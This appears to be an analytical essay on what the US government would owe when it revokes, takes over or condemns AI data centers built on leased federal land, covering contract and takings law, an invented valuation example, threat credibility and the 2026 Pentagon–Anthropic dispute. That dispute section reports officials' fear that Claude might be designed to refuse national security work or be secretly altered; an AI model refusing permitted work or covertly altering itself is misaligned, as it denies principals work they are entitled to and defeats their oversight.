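A district court can issue injunctions, but a company can't get one just by relabeling a contract claim. In *United Aeronautical Corp. v. United States Air Force*, a federal appeals court held that a contractor's claims belonged in the Court of Federal Claims because they fell under the Contract Disputes Act.

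Offshore wind developers did better by challenging government orders in court. Judges in several districts let five projects resume construction after finding the government's national security reasons probably unlawful or too broad, according to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Reimburses TotalEnergies $928M to Scrap Offshore Wind Leases*. A data center company could try the same if officials ordered it to stop work while its lease was still in force.

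The Contract Disputes Act requires the company to submit its claim to the agency's contracting officer before suing. It was long unclear whether this applied to land that the government leases out, because the Act covers four kinds of contract and such a lease is not obviously any of them. In 2010 the Federal Circuit held that the Navy was not making a procurement when it offered its own land for lease, as Crowell & Moring's *CFC Has Jurisdiction Over "Nonprocurement" Protests* explains. But the Act also covers "the disposal of personal property", and property law has traditionally classed a lease, even a lease of land, as personal property. In *Lee's Ford Dock* the Federal Circuit relied on that category to hold that the Act covered the Army's marina lease. The same reasoning should apply to an Army data center lease, and probably to an Energy Department one.

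A developer can lose its money claims if it does not submit them to the contracting officer before taking them to court. *Fort Howard Senior Housing Associates, LLC v. United States* (2015) involved a 65-year enhanced use lease at a veterans' hospital in Maryland. The Department of Veterans Affairs ended the lease in 2009 because the developer had not started building a promised clinic. The developer sued in 2010 and later asked for its lost development fees and profits. The court dismissed those claims because the developer had skipped the contracting officer. In 2015 it ruled that the termination was valid.

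That case took almost five years, and others have taken longer. The oil companies joined their lawsuit in 1992 and won in the Supreme Court in 2000. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2010), a dispute over subsidized housing, the trial court ruled more than twelve years after the government filed its answer, and the appeal continued into 2012.

The delay makes interest important. The government generally pays no interest on a breach claim unless a statute or the contract provides for it. The Contract Disputes Act provides for interest from the date the contracting officer receives the claim. On the $3.4 billion in the example, simple interest at 4 percent over eight years would be about $1.1 billion ($3.4 billion × 0.04 × 8). Lessees therefore have good reason to want the Act to apply, despite the extra step.

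### Whose budget pays

The Treasury pays most large judgments and settlements from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that needs no new vote in Congress. If the Contract Disputes Act covers the claim, the agency must then repay the fund from its own money or ask Congress for more. The agency usually doesn't have to repay the fund for other breach claims.

If courts follow *Lee's Ford Dock*, the Army would therefore owe the fund the full award for a wrongfully terminated data center lease. That should discourage casual terminations. But the Act sets no firm deadline for repayment, so the official who ended the lease might leave long before the Army repays the fund.

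The executive branch can also use the fund to buy its way out of leases. In 2026 the Interior Department agreed to refund what the French energy company TotalEnergies had paid for two offshore wind leases. BOEM, the agency that manages the leases, canceled the North Carolina lease and requested $133,333,333 from the fund through the Justice Department (BOEM, 2026). With the larger New York lease, the refunds totaled $928 million, which the government had apparently paid by late April (Farah, 2026, *Trump admin pays out $1B offshore wind settlement*).

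Some lawmakers and lawyers call the arrangement illegal. The fund exists to pay judgments and to settle actual or threatened lawsuits, and critics doubt that there was a real dispute. In *Trump’s $1B deal sinking offshore wind draws legal scrutiny*, Elizabeth Klein, a former head of BOEM, objects that a company could hold a lease for years, build nothing and get its money back. A similar deal with a data center company would cost far more after the data center was built, because no lessee would accept only a refund of its rent.

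### Lenders and frontier developers

To sue the government for breach, a company normally needs a direct contractual relationship with it, which lawyers call privity. CCA Associates, the owner of the subsidized housing, complained that Congress had taken away its right to pay off its mortgage early. It lost the contract claim because that right came from its agreement with a private lender, even though the government had insured the loan.

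A lender to a data center may have no contract claim against the government, because its loan agreement is with the lessee. Military approval of the mortgage would not necessarily create a promise to the lender. The lender could sue in its own name if the government had signed a separate agreement with it, such as one promising notice of default and a replacement lease. It might also qualify as a third-party beneficiary if the lease showed that the government meant to benefit it directly. Otherwise, the lessee would have to sue, and the lender would depend on its loan agreement for a share of any award.

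A frontier developer that only rents space or buys computing from the lessee normally has no contract with the government. It could sue the lessee, but their contract might excuse the lessee if the government ends the land lease. In construction cases, a main contractor can sometimes claim a subcontractor's losses from the government if it is liable for them itself. If courts extended this rule to data centers, a lessee excused from liability to the developer could not recover the developer's losses from the government. If the developer had signed its own agreement with the agency to protect its space, it could sue for breach of that agreement.

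## What is owed when the government takes the facility

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts normally set the amount at market value, meaning what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller on the day of the taking. They base it on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. If the government seized a data center in an emergency, it would owe the ordinary market price, even if the computers were worth far more to the government that week.

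Market value is harder to determine for a working data center than for an empty field. Several companies may own parts of the data center, and some of their biggest losses, such as a delayed model, may not count as losses of property.

### The price of temporary use

General Motors had leased a warehouse in Chicago since 1928 to store and distribute car parts. In June 1942 the government condemned the use of about 93,000 square feet of it for roughly a year. The company demolished storage bins and cleared the space in eleven days. A jury awarded it $38,597.86, or about 40 cents per square foot, close to the rent for empty space on a long lease.

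In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), General Motors had offered to prove that moving out cost it more than $46,000 and that it lost more than $31,000 in fixtures. It still owed its landlord about $40,000 in rent for the year. The Supreme Court held that the jury had used the wrong measure of compensation, and that the government owed the price a long-term tenant would charge to let someone else move in temporarily. Moving costs count as evidence of that price, and the government must pay for ruined fixtures on top of it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the government could take any building for short, renewable terms and never pay more than ordinary rent.

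A data center operator would also want more than ordinary rent to hand over a running cluster for six months, because it would have to move its users' work elsewhere and later restore the system. A court could consider both costs. But the Court left open whether the government can condemn a service, such as heat or light. Power and cooling are much of what a data center lessee sells, so a government that wanted the lessee to keep supplying them would be safer with a contract or a priority order.

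The Army's takeover of the Kimball Laundry in Omaha is closer to the seizure of a working data center, because the Army kept the business running. The Army took the plant in November 1942 to do laundry for its own personnel and retained most of the 180 employees. One of the three brothers who owned most of the company stayed on as operating manager. The company had no other plant, so it suspended service to its regular customers until the Army left in March 1946.

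In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had temporarily taken over a laundry company's plant. A jury awarded the company $70,000 a year in rent, which covered taxes, insurance, normal depreciation and a return on the plant's value, plus $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear and tear. The company wanted compensation for the fall in the plant's market value during the occupation. The Supreme Court rejected this measure, partly because an owner whose plant had held its value would get nothing.

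AI chips lose value quickly, but rent that covers normal depreciation already includes that loss, so the loss is not a reason to use the measure that the laundry asked for. For a cluster of chips, depreciation might well be the largest part of the rent.

The Court also held, by five votes to four, that the government owed compensation for the laundry's "trade routes", meaning its customer lists and its customers' habit of coming back. The company could not sensibly have opened a second laundry while it waited to get the first one back, or sold its trade routes for a few years and then recovered them. The Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide what a buyer would have paid for temporary control of the trade routes. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, arguing that the Army had never used them.

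A small cloud company with one campus could make the same argument if its customers left during a takeover. It would need solid evidence, such as past earnings that were unusually high for the equipment it owned. A frontier developer with several campuses would have a much weaker claim, because it could keep serving its customers from its other campuses.

### Operating losses and ruined businesses

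In May 1943 the government took possession of the Pewee Coal Company's mine to avert a national strike. It appointed the company's president as operating manager and told him to keep mining and selling coal, according to the U.S. Court of Claims in *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* (1950). The mine had lost $36,128.96 by the time the government left in October. The court awarded the company $2,241.26 of this, about 6 percent, for wage increases that the court attributed to government control.

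The Supreme Court upheld the award in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co., Inc.* (1951). Because the company had not appealed, the Court did not have to decide whether the company could recover the rest. Four justices thought that a government that runs a business should normally bear its losses, as any other owner would. Justice Stanley Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, would have made the government pay only for losses that its own decisions caused.

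A data center company could therefore rely on recovering the extra costs of government control, such as more guards or higher-priced electricity, but it could not be confident of recovering losses it would have suffered anyway. Under the same case, there could be a taking even if officials left the same managers in place and merely told them whose orders to follow.

A company that loses its site permanently generally gets no compensation for the lost business. During the First World War, the government acquired land in Maryland for the Aberdeen Proving Ground, including 440 acres on which the Mitchell family's business grew and canned a special grade of corn. According to Quimbee's *Mitchell v. United States*, a summary for law students, the government paid $76,000 for the land. The owners could not find other land that would grow the corn, and asked for another $100,000 for the lost business.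 The U.S. Supreme Court refused in 1925 because Congress had provided compensation only for interests in the land. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the destruction of the business was an unintended result of taking the land.

The laundry could recover for customers it lost temporarily, although the corn growers got nothing for a business they lost altogether. The Court explained in *Kimball Laundry* that an owner who loses a site for good is usually free to start again elsewhere, while an owner who expects to get it back has to wait.

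If the government permanently took the campus where a frontier developer was training its next model, the developer might lose a year and its lead over its competitors. Under *Mitchell*, it would probably not be compensated for either loss.

### *Almota* and *Fuller*

On the same day in 1973, the Supreme Court decided two cases about whether the government must pay for value that depends on permission to use someone else's land.

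The Almota company had run a grain elevator beside a railroad in Washington State since 1919, on land leased from the railroad. The lease had seven and a half years left when the government condemned it for a dam. The government offered to pay only for the use of the buildings during those years. In *Almota Farmers Elevator & Warehouse Co. v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed what a buyer would have paid for the buildings. A buyer would have expected the railroad to renew the lease, as it had for almost half a century, and so would have paid more.

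*United States v. Fuller* (1973) concerned a cattle ranch in western Arizona. The ranchers owned 1,280 acres and grazed cattle on another 31,461 acres of federal land, under permits that the government could revoke. The government condemned 920 of the acres they owned. Those acres were worth more to a buyer because they were next to the federal grazing land, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for that added value, since it could have removed it at any time by revoking the permits.

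Both votes were five to four, and Justice Potter Stewart was the only member of both majorities. Justice Lewis Powell, who dissented in *Fuller*, pointed out that the government had not revoked the permits and had no apparent plan to do so. The trial judge had told the jury to consider the risk of revocation, which would have reduced the award but still allowed the permits to add to it. The majority excluded any value the permits added, however small the risk of revocation.

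### A lease the government can revoke at any time

*Fuller* should govern a data center lease that the Army can revoke at will. The government would not have to pay for value that it could have ended by written notice, even if private buyers would pay nearly full price for the site because they thought the Army would almost never revoke the lease.

Lower courts have applied the rule to structures that companies built, as well as to grazing land. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. 42.13 Acres of Land* (1996) cites the court's earlier decision about a towboat company that had put pilings and dikes in a river under permits revocable at will. The government destroyed them when it enlarged a dam, and it owed the company nothing.

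The lessee could point out that the law behind the grazing permits stated that they created no property rights, whereas a lease is property until the government revokes it. The lessee could also cite the Court's warning in *Fuller* against pushing its principle to its logical conclusion. With these arguments, the lessee might recover payment for a notice period that the lease required and for equipment the lessee had a right to remove, but probably not the value of a building for the remaining decades of the lease.

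What the government owes is less clear if the lease limits its right to revoke. Under a clause like the Navy's at San Diego, a government that took a data center to run its own computers could invoke *Fuller*, but one that only wanted to stop a training run would have more trouble doing so.

### A lease the government cannot revoke

If the government has no right to revoke the lease, the lessee owns the use of the land until the lease ends, and the government has to pay for the remaining term. *Almota* supports valuing the building over that term as part of a working site, not as scrap, even if the government plans to knock it down.

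The lessee could not, however, use *Almota* to claim compensation for the years after the lease expires. The Almota company leased from a railroad that had every reason to renew, whereas a data center's landlord is the government, which has kept the right to do something else with the land when the lease ends. Justice Powell drew this distinction in a concurring opinion in *Almota*. If the government had already owned the railroad for other reasons, he wrote, it could have acted as an ordinary landlord, and its tenants would have borne the risk that it changed its plans.

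The closest case involves a small private hydroelectric plant that Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) ran on the Stanislaus River in California, partly on federal land. In July 1976, ten and a half months before the plant's license ran out, the government took the land around it for a much larger dam, which cut off the plant's water. PG&E claimed $102 million, arguing that the government would otherwise have renewed the license. It received $1.3 million, which covered the remaining months of the license and the plant's salvage value.

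The Ninth Circuit upheld that figure. It followed *Fuller* because the government owned the land whose future use was in dispute. But it treated the remaining ten and a half months as PG&E's property, and noted that the company had protected itself against policy changes by getting a 48-year license. By the same reasoning, a data center lessee with 44 years left should be able to claim all 44 as its property.

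*Fuller* does not excuse the government from paying for the value of a lease it has promised not to revoke. The government could have removed the ranchers' extra value without paying anyone, but it cannot do that to such a lease. It could still cite the opinion's mention of value "that the Government has created" and argue that it creates the value of every lease it signs, but that reading is too broad. If the lease omitted the right to revoke but nobody had made the finding that the military leasing law requires, the government would probably try to reduce the award by arguing that the lease was revocable all along.

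Renewal would make little difference in year six of a 50-year lease, but it would matter a great deal in year 22 of the 25-year leases that the Army offered in November 2026, when a lessee might have just installed new equipment. If the lease gave the lessee an option to extend, the extension would be part of its property. If the extension required the Army's agreement, the lessee would be in PG&E's position.

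### Clauses that set or cancel the payment

In 1955 the government extended PG&E's license from 1977 to 2005 so that the company could get long-term financing. The government added that if it took the plant for the new dam, it would pay no more than it would have owed under the old license. The license therefore ran until 2005, but compensation for that taking was capped as if it expired in 1977. An agency could put a similar term in a 50-year data center lease, and a lender that looked only at the expiry date would overestimate its security.

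Federal power licenses can also set a price for a takeover. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed when PG&E asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, describes the usual rule. When a license expires, the government may take over the project by paying the company's net investment, up to the project's market value, plus damages for harm to some of the company's other property. *Dam Decommissioning at Relicensing* (1996) describes net investment as essentially the original cost plus improvements, minus depreciation. PG&E's original license had waived these provisions, so the company had no promised price.

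This formula would suit a data center's building and power plant. It would repay most of what the lessee had spent without requiring anyone to forecast rents decades ahead. However, an agency might need Congress's permission to promise such a payment. Congress gave that permission for power projects.

Many commercial leases contain a clause that ends them automatically if the government condemns the property. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a tenant with such a clause had no right to compensation. Tenants without one could recover the value of using the space for the rest of their term, minus the agreed rent. A frontier developer that rents a building at the market rate would therefore get little even without the clause, unless rents had risen since it signed.

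### Chips

The Constitution requires the government to pay for personal property it takes, just as it does for land and buildings, and the chips are probably personal property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a program that required raisin growers to give the government part of their crop, as much as 47 percent in one year. A California family refused, and the government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The Court held that the demand was a taking and that the government must pay when it takes a car, just as when it takes a home.

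If the government took a cluster's chips, it would owe the owner their market value on that day, even if the owner had no lease with the government and the chips stood on federal land. But the Court distinguished taking property from regulating its use. The owner of personal property has to expect that a new rule might make it worthless. A law against training models above a certain size could greatly reduce a cluster's value, and the owner might get no compensation.

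The government might also owe less than the market price if its own demand had pushed that price up. *Fuller* describes a case in which the government requisitioned a tugboat in 1942, and the owner could not recover the part of the price that came from the government's wartime need for tugs. During an AI emergency, officials might be buying every chip they could find, and they would argue that they should pay the price from before they started buying.

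If the government permanently condemned only the building, the owner would have to pay to move its chips out, because compensation for a permanent taking does not normally cover moving costs. In a six-month takeover, those costs could count toward compensation, as they did for General Motors.

### Model weights

A model's weights are valuable mainly because other people don't have them, so trade secret law is the law most likely to protect them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it gave the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. The agency wanted to use the data to assess competitors' products and to publish some of it.

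Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on what the law had promised when it submitted the data:

- Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not say how the agency could use the data. Monsanto had no promise of secrecy to rely on, so it had no claim.
- From then until September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and promised to protect them. If the agency broke that promise, it could owe compensation.
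- After that, the law told companies how the agency would use and publish their data. A company that still applied for approval had accepted those terms.

A developer that installs its model on a classified government system should therefore read the agreement closely. If the agreement lets the agency copy the weights in an emergency, copying them on those terms would probably not be a taking. If the agency promises to keep the weights secret and use them only for certain work, the developer would have a good claim if officials broke either promise. A developer that had never given the government its weights would have an even stronger claim if officials copied them from seized machines.

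The government might try to require access to model weights as a condition of the land lease. In *Horne*, the Court held that the government could not demand raisins in return for letting growers sell the rest of their crop, because selling raisins is not a special government benefit. A long lease of federal land looks much more like such a benefit, so a lessee that accepted the condition would probably have no claim. A developer that only rented space and never agreed to the condition would have a stronger claim.

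AI companies have started to use this argument. According to LawAI, a research institute, xAI is challenging a California law on the ground that it would force the company to disclose trade secrets and so destroy their value. The law covers information about training data, not weights.

Courts would find model weights hard to price because developers rarely sell those of their best models, and a model's training cost is not necessarily what a buyer would pay for it. The developer would also still have its own copy. If officials used their copy in secret, the closest measure of what is owed would probably be the fee for a license of the same length. If the weights leaked, the developer could claim the fall in their value, which might be most of their value for a leading model and very little for one that free models had already matched.

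### When the lessee has to sue for breach instead

A company can't always choose between just compensation and breach damages, because courts generally hold that if its right came from a contract with the government, it must seek its remedy under that contract.

NASA had agreed to launch Hughes's satellites on the space shuttle, but after the *Challenger* disaster, President Reagan announced that the shuttle would no longer carry commercial satellites. In *Hughes Communications Galaxy v. United States* (2001), Hughes won about $103 million for breach of contract, but the Federal Circuit rejected its claim that the government had also taken its property. The court reasoned that the government had acted like a commercial party in making the contract, so Hughes had to rely on the contract.

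On this reasoning, a lessee whose lease the government wrongly ends for default has a breach claim and usually no takings claim. The takings rules apply in other situations:

- The government uses a power that no private landlord has, such as a condemnation suit or an emergency statute.
- It takes something outside the lease, such as the lessee's servers.
- It takes property from a company that has no contract with it, such as an outside owner of the chips.

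The line between a contract claim and a takings claim is not always clear. If soldiers took over a site and officials later said they were enforcing the lease, a careful lessee would bring both. A takings claim also depends on officials having had authority to act. If they had none, as in *Youngstown*, the lessee could ask a court to order the property returned.

The type of claim matters most to lenders and chip owners, who often have no contract with the government to sue on. A mortgage lender can normally claim a share of a condemnation award. Just compensation also includes interest for any delay in payment after the taking, which is not always available for a breach of contract claim.

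### An invented example

All the figures below are invented. A lessee spent $2 billion on a building and power plant on federal land. A different company owns the chips, which cost $6 billion. The government acts at the end of year six of a 50-year lease. The example also assumes the following:

- **Building and power plant.** The lessee earns $250 million a year after running costs and ground rent. At a discount rate of 10 percent, 44 more years of this income are worth about $2.5 billion, and a buyer would pay that much. If the lessee has to leave, it can sell its removable equipment for $300 million.
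- **Chips.** They have been running for three years and lose 30 percent of their remaining value each year. They are now worth $6 billion × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about $2.1 billion. Moving them would cost $100 million.
- **Developer.** A frontier developer rents the building and the chips at market rates, and stops paying whenever it loses the use of them. It has other sites, and nobody copies its model.
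- **Lease.** In the first case, the government can revoke at any time and has promised no payment. In the other three, it has no right to revoke.

Interest, legal fees and the cost of clearing the site are left out.

| | Lessee | Owner of the chips | Developer | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid revocation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Wrongful default | $2.2 billion | Probably nothing | Nothing | $2.2 billion |
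| Six-month takeover | $175 million | $440 million | Probably nothing | About $615 million |
| Permanent condemnation | $2.5 billion | $2.1 billion, if the government takes the chips | Nothing | $4.6 billion, or $2.5 billion without the chips |

If the government validly revokes the lease, the lessee sells its equipment for $300 million and loses a site that buyers might have valued at $2.5 billion. The owner of the chips pays $100 million to move them. If the government condemned the revocable lease instead, *Fuller* would probably limit what it owes the lessee to $300 million.

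If the government wrongly declares the lessee in default, the lessee gets the $2.5 billion it would have earned, minus the $300 million from selling its equipment. A cautious court might count only the income from a signed tenant. If the lessee had 17 years left on a 20-year lease, the award would fall to about $1.7 billion. The drop is fairly small because distant income adds little to the present value.

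The owner of the chips has no contract with the government, so it would probably receive no compensation if it could collect them promptly. If the government locked the gate for six months, the chips would lose about $340 million in value, and the owner could then claim that the government had temporarily taken them.

If the government takes over the facility for six months, it owes the lessee $125 million for half a year's income and an assumed $50 million for extra wear and restoring the site. The government pays the running costs itself. Rent for the chips covers the $340 million in value they lose over the six months, plus a return of about $100 million on their value. The rent could be higher if computing were scarce.

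If the government permanently condemns the facility, the lessee gets the market value of its lease, building and power plant. This matches the lessee's loss in the default case, since the lessee no longer has any equipment to sell.

| Assumption changed | Part of the condemnation award affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips lose 15 or 50 percent a year, not 30 | Chips, $2.1 billion | $3.7 billion or $0.8 billion |
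| The government could have revoked the lease | Building and power plant, $2.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| The owner removes the chips | Chips, $2.1 billion | Nothing |
| Discount rate of 8 or 12 percent, not 10 | Building and power plant, $2.5 billion | $3.0 billion or $2.1 billion |

The condemnation award depends most on how much value the chips have lost. The range in the table is already $2.9 billion, and if the owner had replaced the chips just before the taking, the government would owe the full $6 billion for them. No reliable depreciation rate exists for chips that will be three years old in the 2030s. Old chips could hold their value well if computing stays scarce, or become nearly worthless if a much better chip comes out.

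The same assumption has less effect on the cost of a short takeover. If the chips lose 15 percent of their value a year, six months' rent for them would be about $470 million, and at 50 percent it would be about $260 million. Chips that lose value faster are worth much less after three years, but their rent is a larger share of that value.

If the government only wants to remove the company and leaves the chips to their owner, the right to revoke affects what it owes far more than anything else. The government pays nothing if it has that right, and otherwise pays about $2.2 billion for a wrongful default or $2.5 billion for a condemnation.

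## How credible the threat is

A government that can close a data center may not have to. A frontier developer that fears losing the site might agree to officials' demands, such as pausing a training run or dropping a limit on how the military uses its models. This works only if the threat is credible, meaning the developer believes that if it refused, the government would gain more by carrying out the threat than by backing down.

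A right to revoke the lease makes an agency's threat more credible because it makes the threat easier to carry out. But the agency could hold that right and never use it, perhaps because the base depends on the site's power plant. A developer might still worry about an agency without the right if the agency's officials did not mind losing a lawsuit.

### What officials would weigh

Suppose the developer has refused a demand. If officials carry out the threat, they gain whatever it is worth to them to stop the cluster or use it. That could be an enormous amount if they think a model in training is dangerous, and very little if the quarrel is over contract terms. They would then subtract several costs:

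- Compensation, or at least the part of it they care about. If the Judgment Fund pays an award eight years later, the official who ended the lease may not count it at all.
- Delay. A lessee with a plausible defense can stay on the land for months while the developer prepares to work elsewhere.
- The loss of a supplier, if the government uses the developer's models or takes electricity from the site.
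- Dearer leases in future, because other companies and their lenders would have seen what happened.
- Politics. An eviction might start a congressional investigation. It might also please the President's supporters, in which case it belongs on the other side.

Backing down would also hurt the government, because developers would take its next threat less seriously and officials who had made this one in public would look weak.

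### A threat that holds and a threat that fails

Game theorists would treat this as a two-step game. The developer first decides whether to comply or refuse. If it refuses, the government decides whether to back down or evict the lessee, in which case the developer would lose its space. The game is solved backward, by working out what the government would do after a refusal and then what a developer that expected this would choose.

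The figures below are invented, in billions of dollars. The compensation is the $2.2 billion from the earlier example of a wrongful default.

| Effect on the government | Lease revocable at will | No right to revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Value of stopping the training run | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Compensation | 0 | −2.2 |
| Delay | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Lost supplier | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Dearer future leases | −0.3 | −0.3 |
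| Politics | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| **Total if it evicts** | **+0.6** | **−1.6** |
| **Total if it backs down** | **−0.2** | **−0.2** |

If the government can revoke the lease at will, it would evict a developer that refused to comply with its demands. Suppose complying would cost the developer $1 billion and losing the site would cost it $3 billion, none of which it could recover as a tenant. The developer would comply, and the government would not have to evict it. If the government has no right to revoke the lease, it would lose less by backing down than by trying to evict. The developer knows this, so it would refuse.

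The threat stops being credible once officials treat more than $0.8 billion of compensation as a cost. Even without a right to revoke, it would therefore be credible if they treated less than 36 percent of the $2.2 billion in compensation as a cost.

A real developer would be unsure whether the government would evict it. If the developer puts the chance of eviction at *q*, refusing costs it *q* × $3 billion on average, so it should comply when *q* is above one third.

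A credible threat of eviction can still fail. If the developer had other sites and eviction would cost it only $0.6 billion, it would refuse a $1 billion demand even if refusing meant certain eviction. It would also refuse if it expected officials to evict it even if it complied.

Nobody could reliably estimate the value of stopping the training run. Officials who feared a catastrophe might put it at $50 billion, in which case the lease terms would not affect their decision. The terms matter most in ordinary disputes.

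### What lenders would charge

Lenders can go through the same reasoning before anyone builds the data center. Suppose that each year there is a probability *p* that the government revokes the lease, and that the lender then loses a share *L* of what it is owed. To break even, it needs roughly this much extra interest:

*Extra interest ≈ p × L*

If lenders expect a 1 percent chance of revocation each year and a loss of 60 percent of the debt if it happens, they would need to add 0.6 percentage points to the interest rate to cover the expected loss (0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006). On $2 billion of debt, the lessee would pay an extra $12 million a year.

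The exact break-even figure is *p* × *L* × (1 + *r*) / (1 − *p*), where *r* is the interest rate without the risk. If *r* is 6 percent and the yearly chance of revocation is 1 percent, the lender needs 0.64 points, close to the shortcut's 0.6. The shortcut is less accurate at higher risks. At a 5 percent yearly chance, it gives 3 points, while the exact formula gives 3.35, or about $67 million a year. Over 20 years, the chance of revocation is 64 percent at 5 percent a year, compared with 18 percent at 1 percent a year.

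These are minimums, because a bank also charges for bearing the risk. At some point it may refuse to lend, as military officials told GAO commercial lenders would.

The government probably bears much of the cost of the extra interest, even though the lessee pays it, because a bidder that expects to spend $12 million a year more on its loan will offer less for the land. If the site would otherwise have brought in $10 million a year in rent, the right to revoke costs more than that rent.

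Lenders price the chance, *p*, that the government actually revokes the lease. If they were sure that every developer would give in, *p* could be close to zero even though the threat was strong. But the lessee is the borrower, and its tenant decides whether to give in. If OpenAI refused a demand about a building on federal land in Ohio, SB Energy's lenders could lose their security because of a dispute in which they had no say.

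An agency could lower the interest rate on a facility's debt by promising to repay most of that debt if it revoked the lease. Cutting the lender's loss from 60 to 10 percent would cut the extra interest charged for the risk of revocation from 0.6 to 0.1 percentage points. But the promise would also make eviction more expensive for the government, which would make the threat less credible.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

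The best recent evidence on how a frontier developer responds to a government threat comes from a dispute unrelated to land. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

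On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop its restrictions. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to work without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

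The government carried out its threat to exclude Anthropic, though it never invoked the Defense Production Act. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the label and told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Agencies obeyed within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is also negotiating the data center lease at Savannah River, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

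Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. The courts have since reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for publicly criticizing them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott by private companies. But she left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. Her March order "does not require the Department of War to use Anthropic's products or services" (Lin, 2026).

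In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under a separate law, 41 U.S.C. 4713. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

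On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse bases the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch.

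### What the dispute suggests about leases

Officials carried out their threat to exclude Anthropic, but the company still didn't change its position. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" three days before cutting it off, so officials were willing to lose a supplier they valued. Anthropic feared that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It evidently cared more about the two restrictions, or expected the courts to protect it. A developer facing eviction might also refuse to change its position.

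The label also hurt Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer would have. The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with worries about the government's measures. Ending a land lease would affect only one site and the companies on it, so a government that wants to frighten a frontier developer may have better tools than its rights as a landlord.

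Anthropic probably could not have avoided the measures by accepting the Pentagon's terms. Government lawyers argued that the company could still have secretly altered its models after accepting them, and Lin's order treats this as a concession that acceptance alone would not have prevented the measures. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon official running the talks, emailed Amodei on March 4, a day after the formal designation, that "we are very close here". Anthropic could reasonably have concluded either that compliance would help or that it would not, and a threat is weaker when its target is unsure whether complying will help.

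The two threats also undermined each other in court. Using the Defense Production Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label implied that it was a danger. Lin cited the contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. An agency that threatened both to evict a developer as a security risk and to take over its cluster for military work would face the same problem.

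A threat has no effect unless the developer hears it, but an official who told a developer to change its model or lose its site would be giving the developer evidence for a First Amendment claim. A court can act quickly on such a claim, since Judge Lin issued her first injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued.

The government would have a stronger legal position if it used a right to revoke at will quietly and without insulting anyone. The lessee would then have little evidence of the government's motive except the timing. But other developers might not learn why the lessee had lost its land, so the eviction would deter them less.

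The D.C. Circuit's decision helps the government more directly. The majority accepted a security concern about what a company might do, without proof that it had done anything. Judges would probably defer at least as much to a commander who did not trust a company operating inside a military base. A reversal by the full court would weaken that argument.

### Offshore wind leases

The Interior Department's recent attempts to stop offshore wind farms are a closer match for data centers, because companies build the wind farms at their own expense on seabed leased from the department. The department first issued stop-work orders and later began paying companies to leave.

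On August 22, 2025, the department halted Revolution Wind, a wind farm off New England that was 80 percent complete, citing unspecified national security concerns. Judge Royce Lamberth lifted the order about a month later (Bloomberg Government, *Orsted Venture Wins Court Ruling to Restart Wind Farm Work*). The company told the court it was losing more than $2 million a day (Hartford Business Journal, *Judge orders Trump administration to lift Revolution Wind stop-work order*). At that rate, it lost about $60 million before the judge lifted the order.

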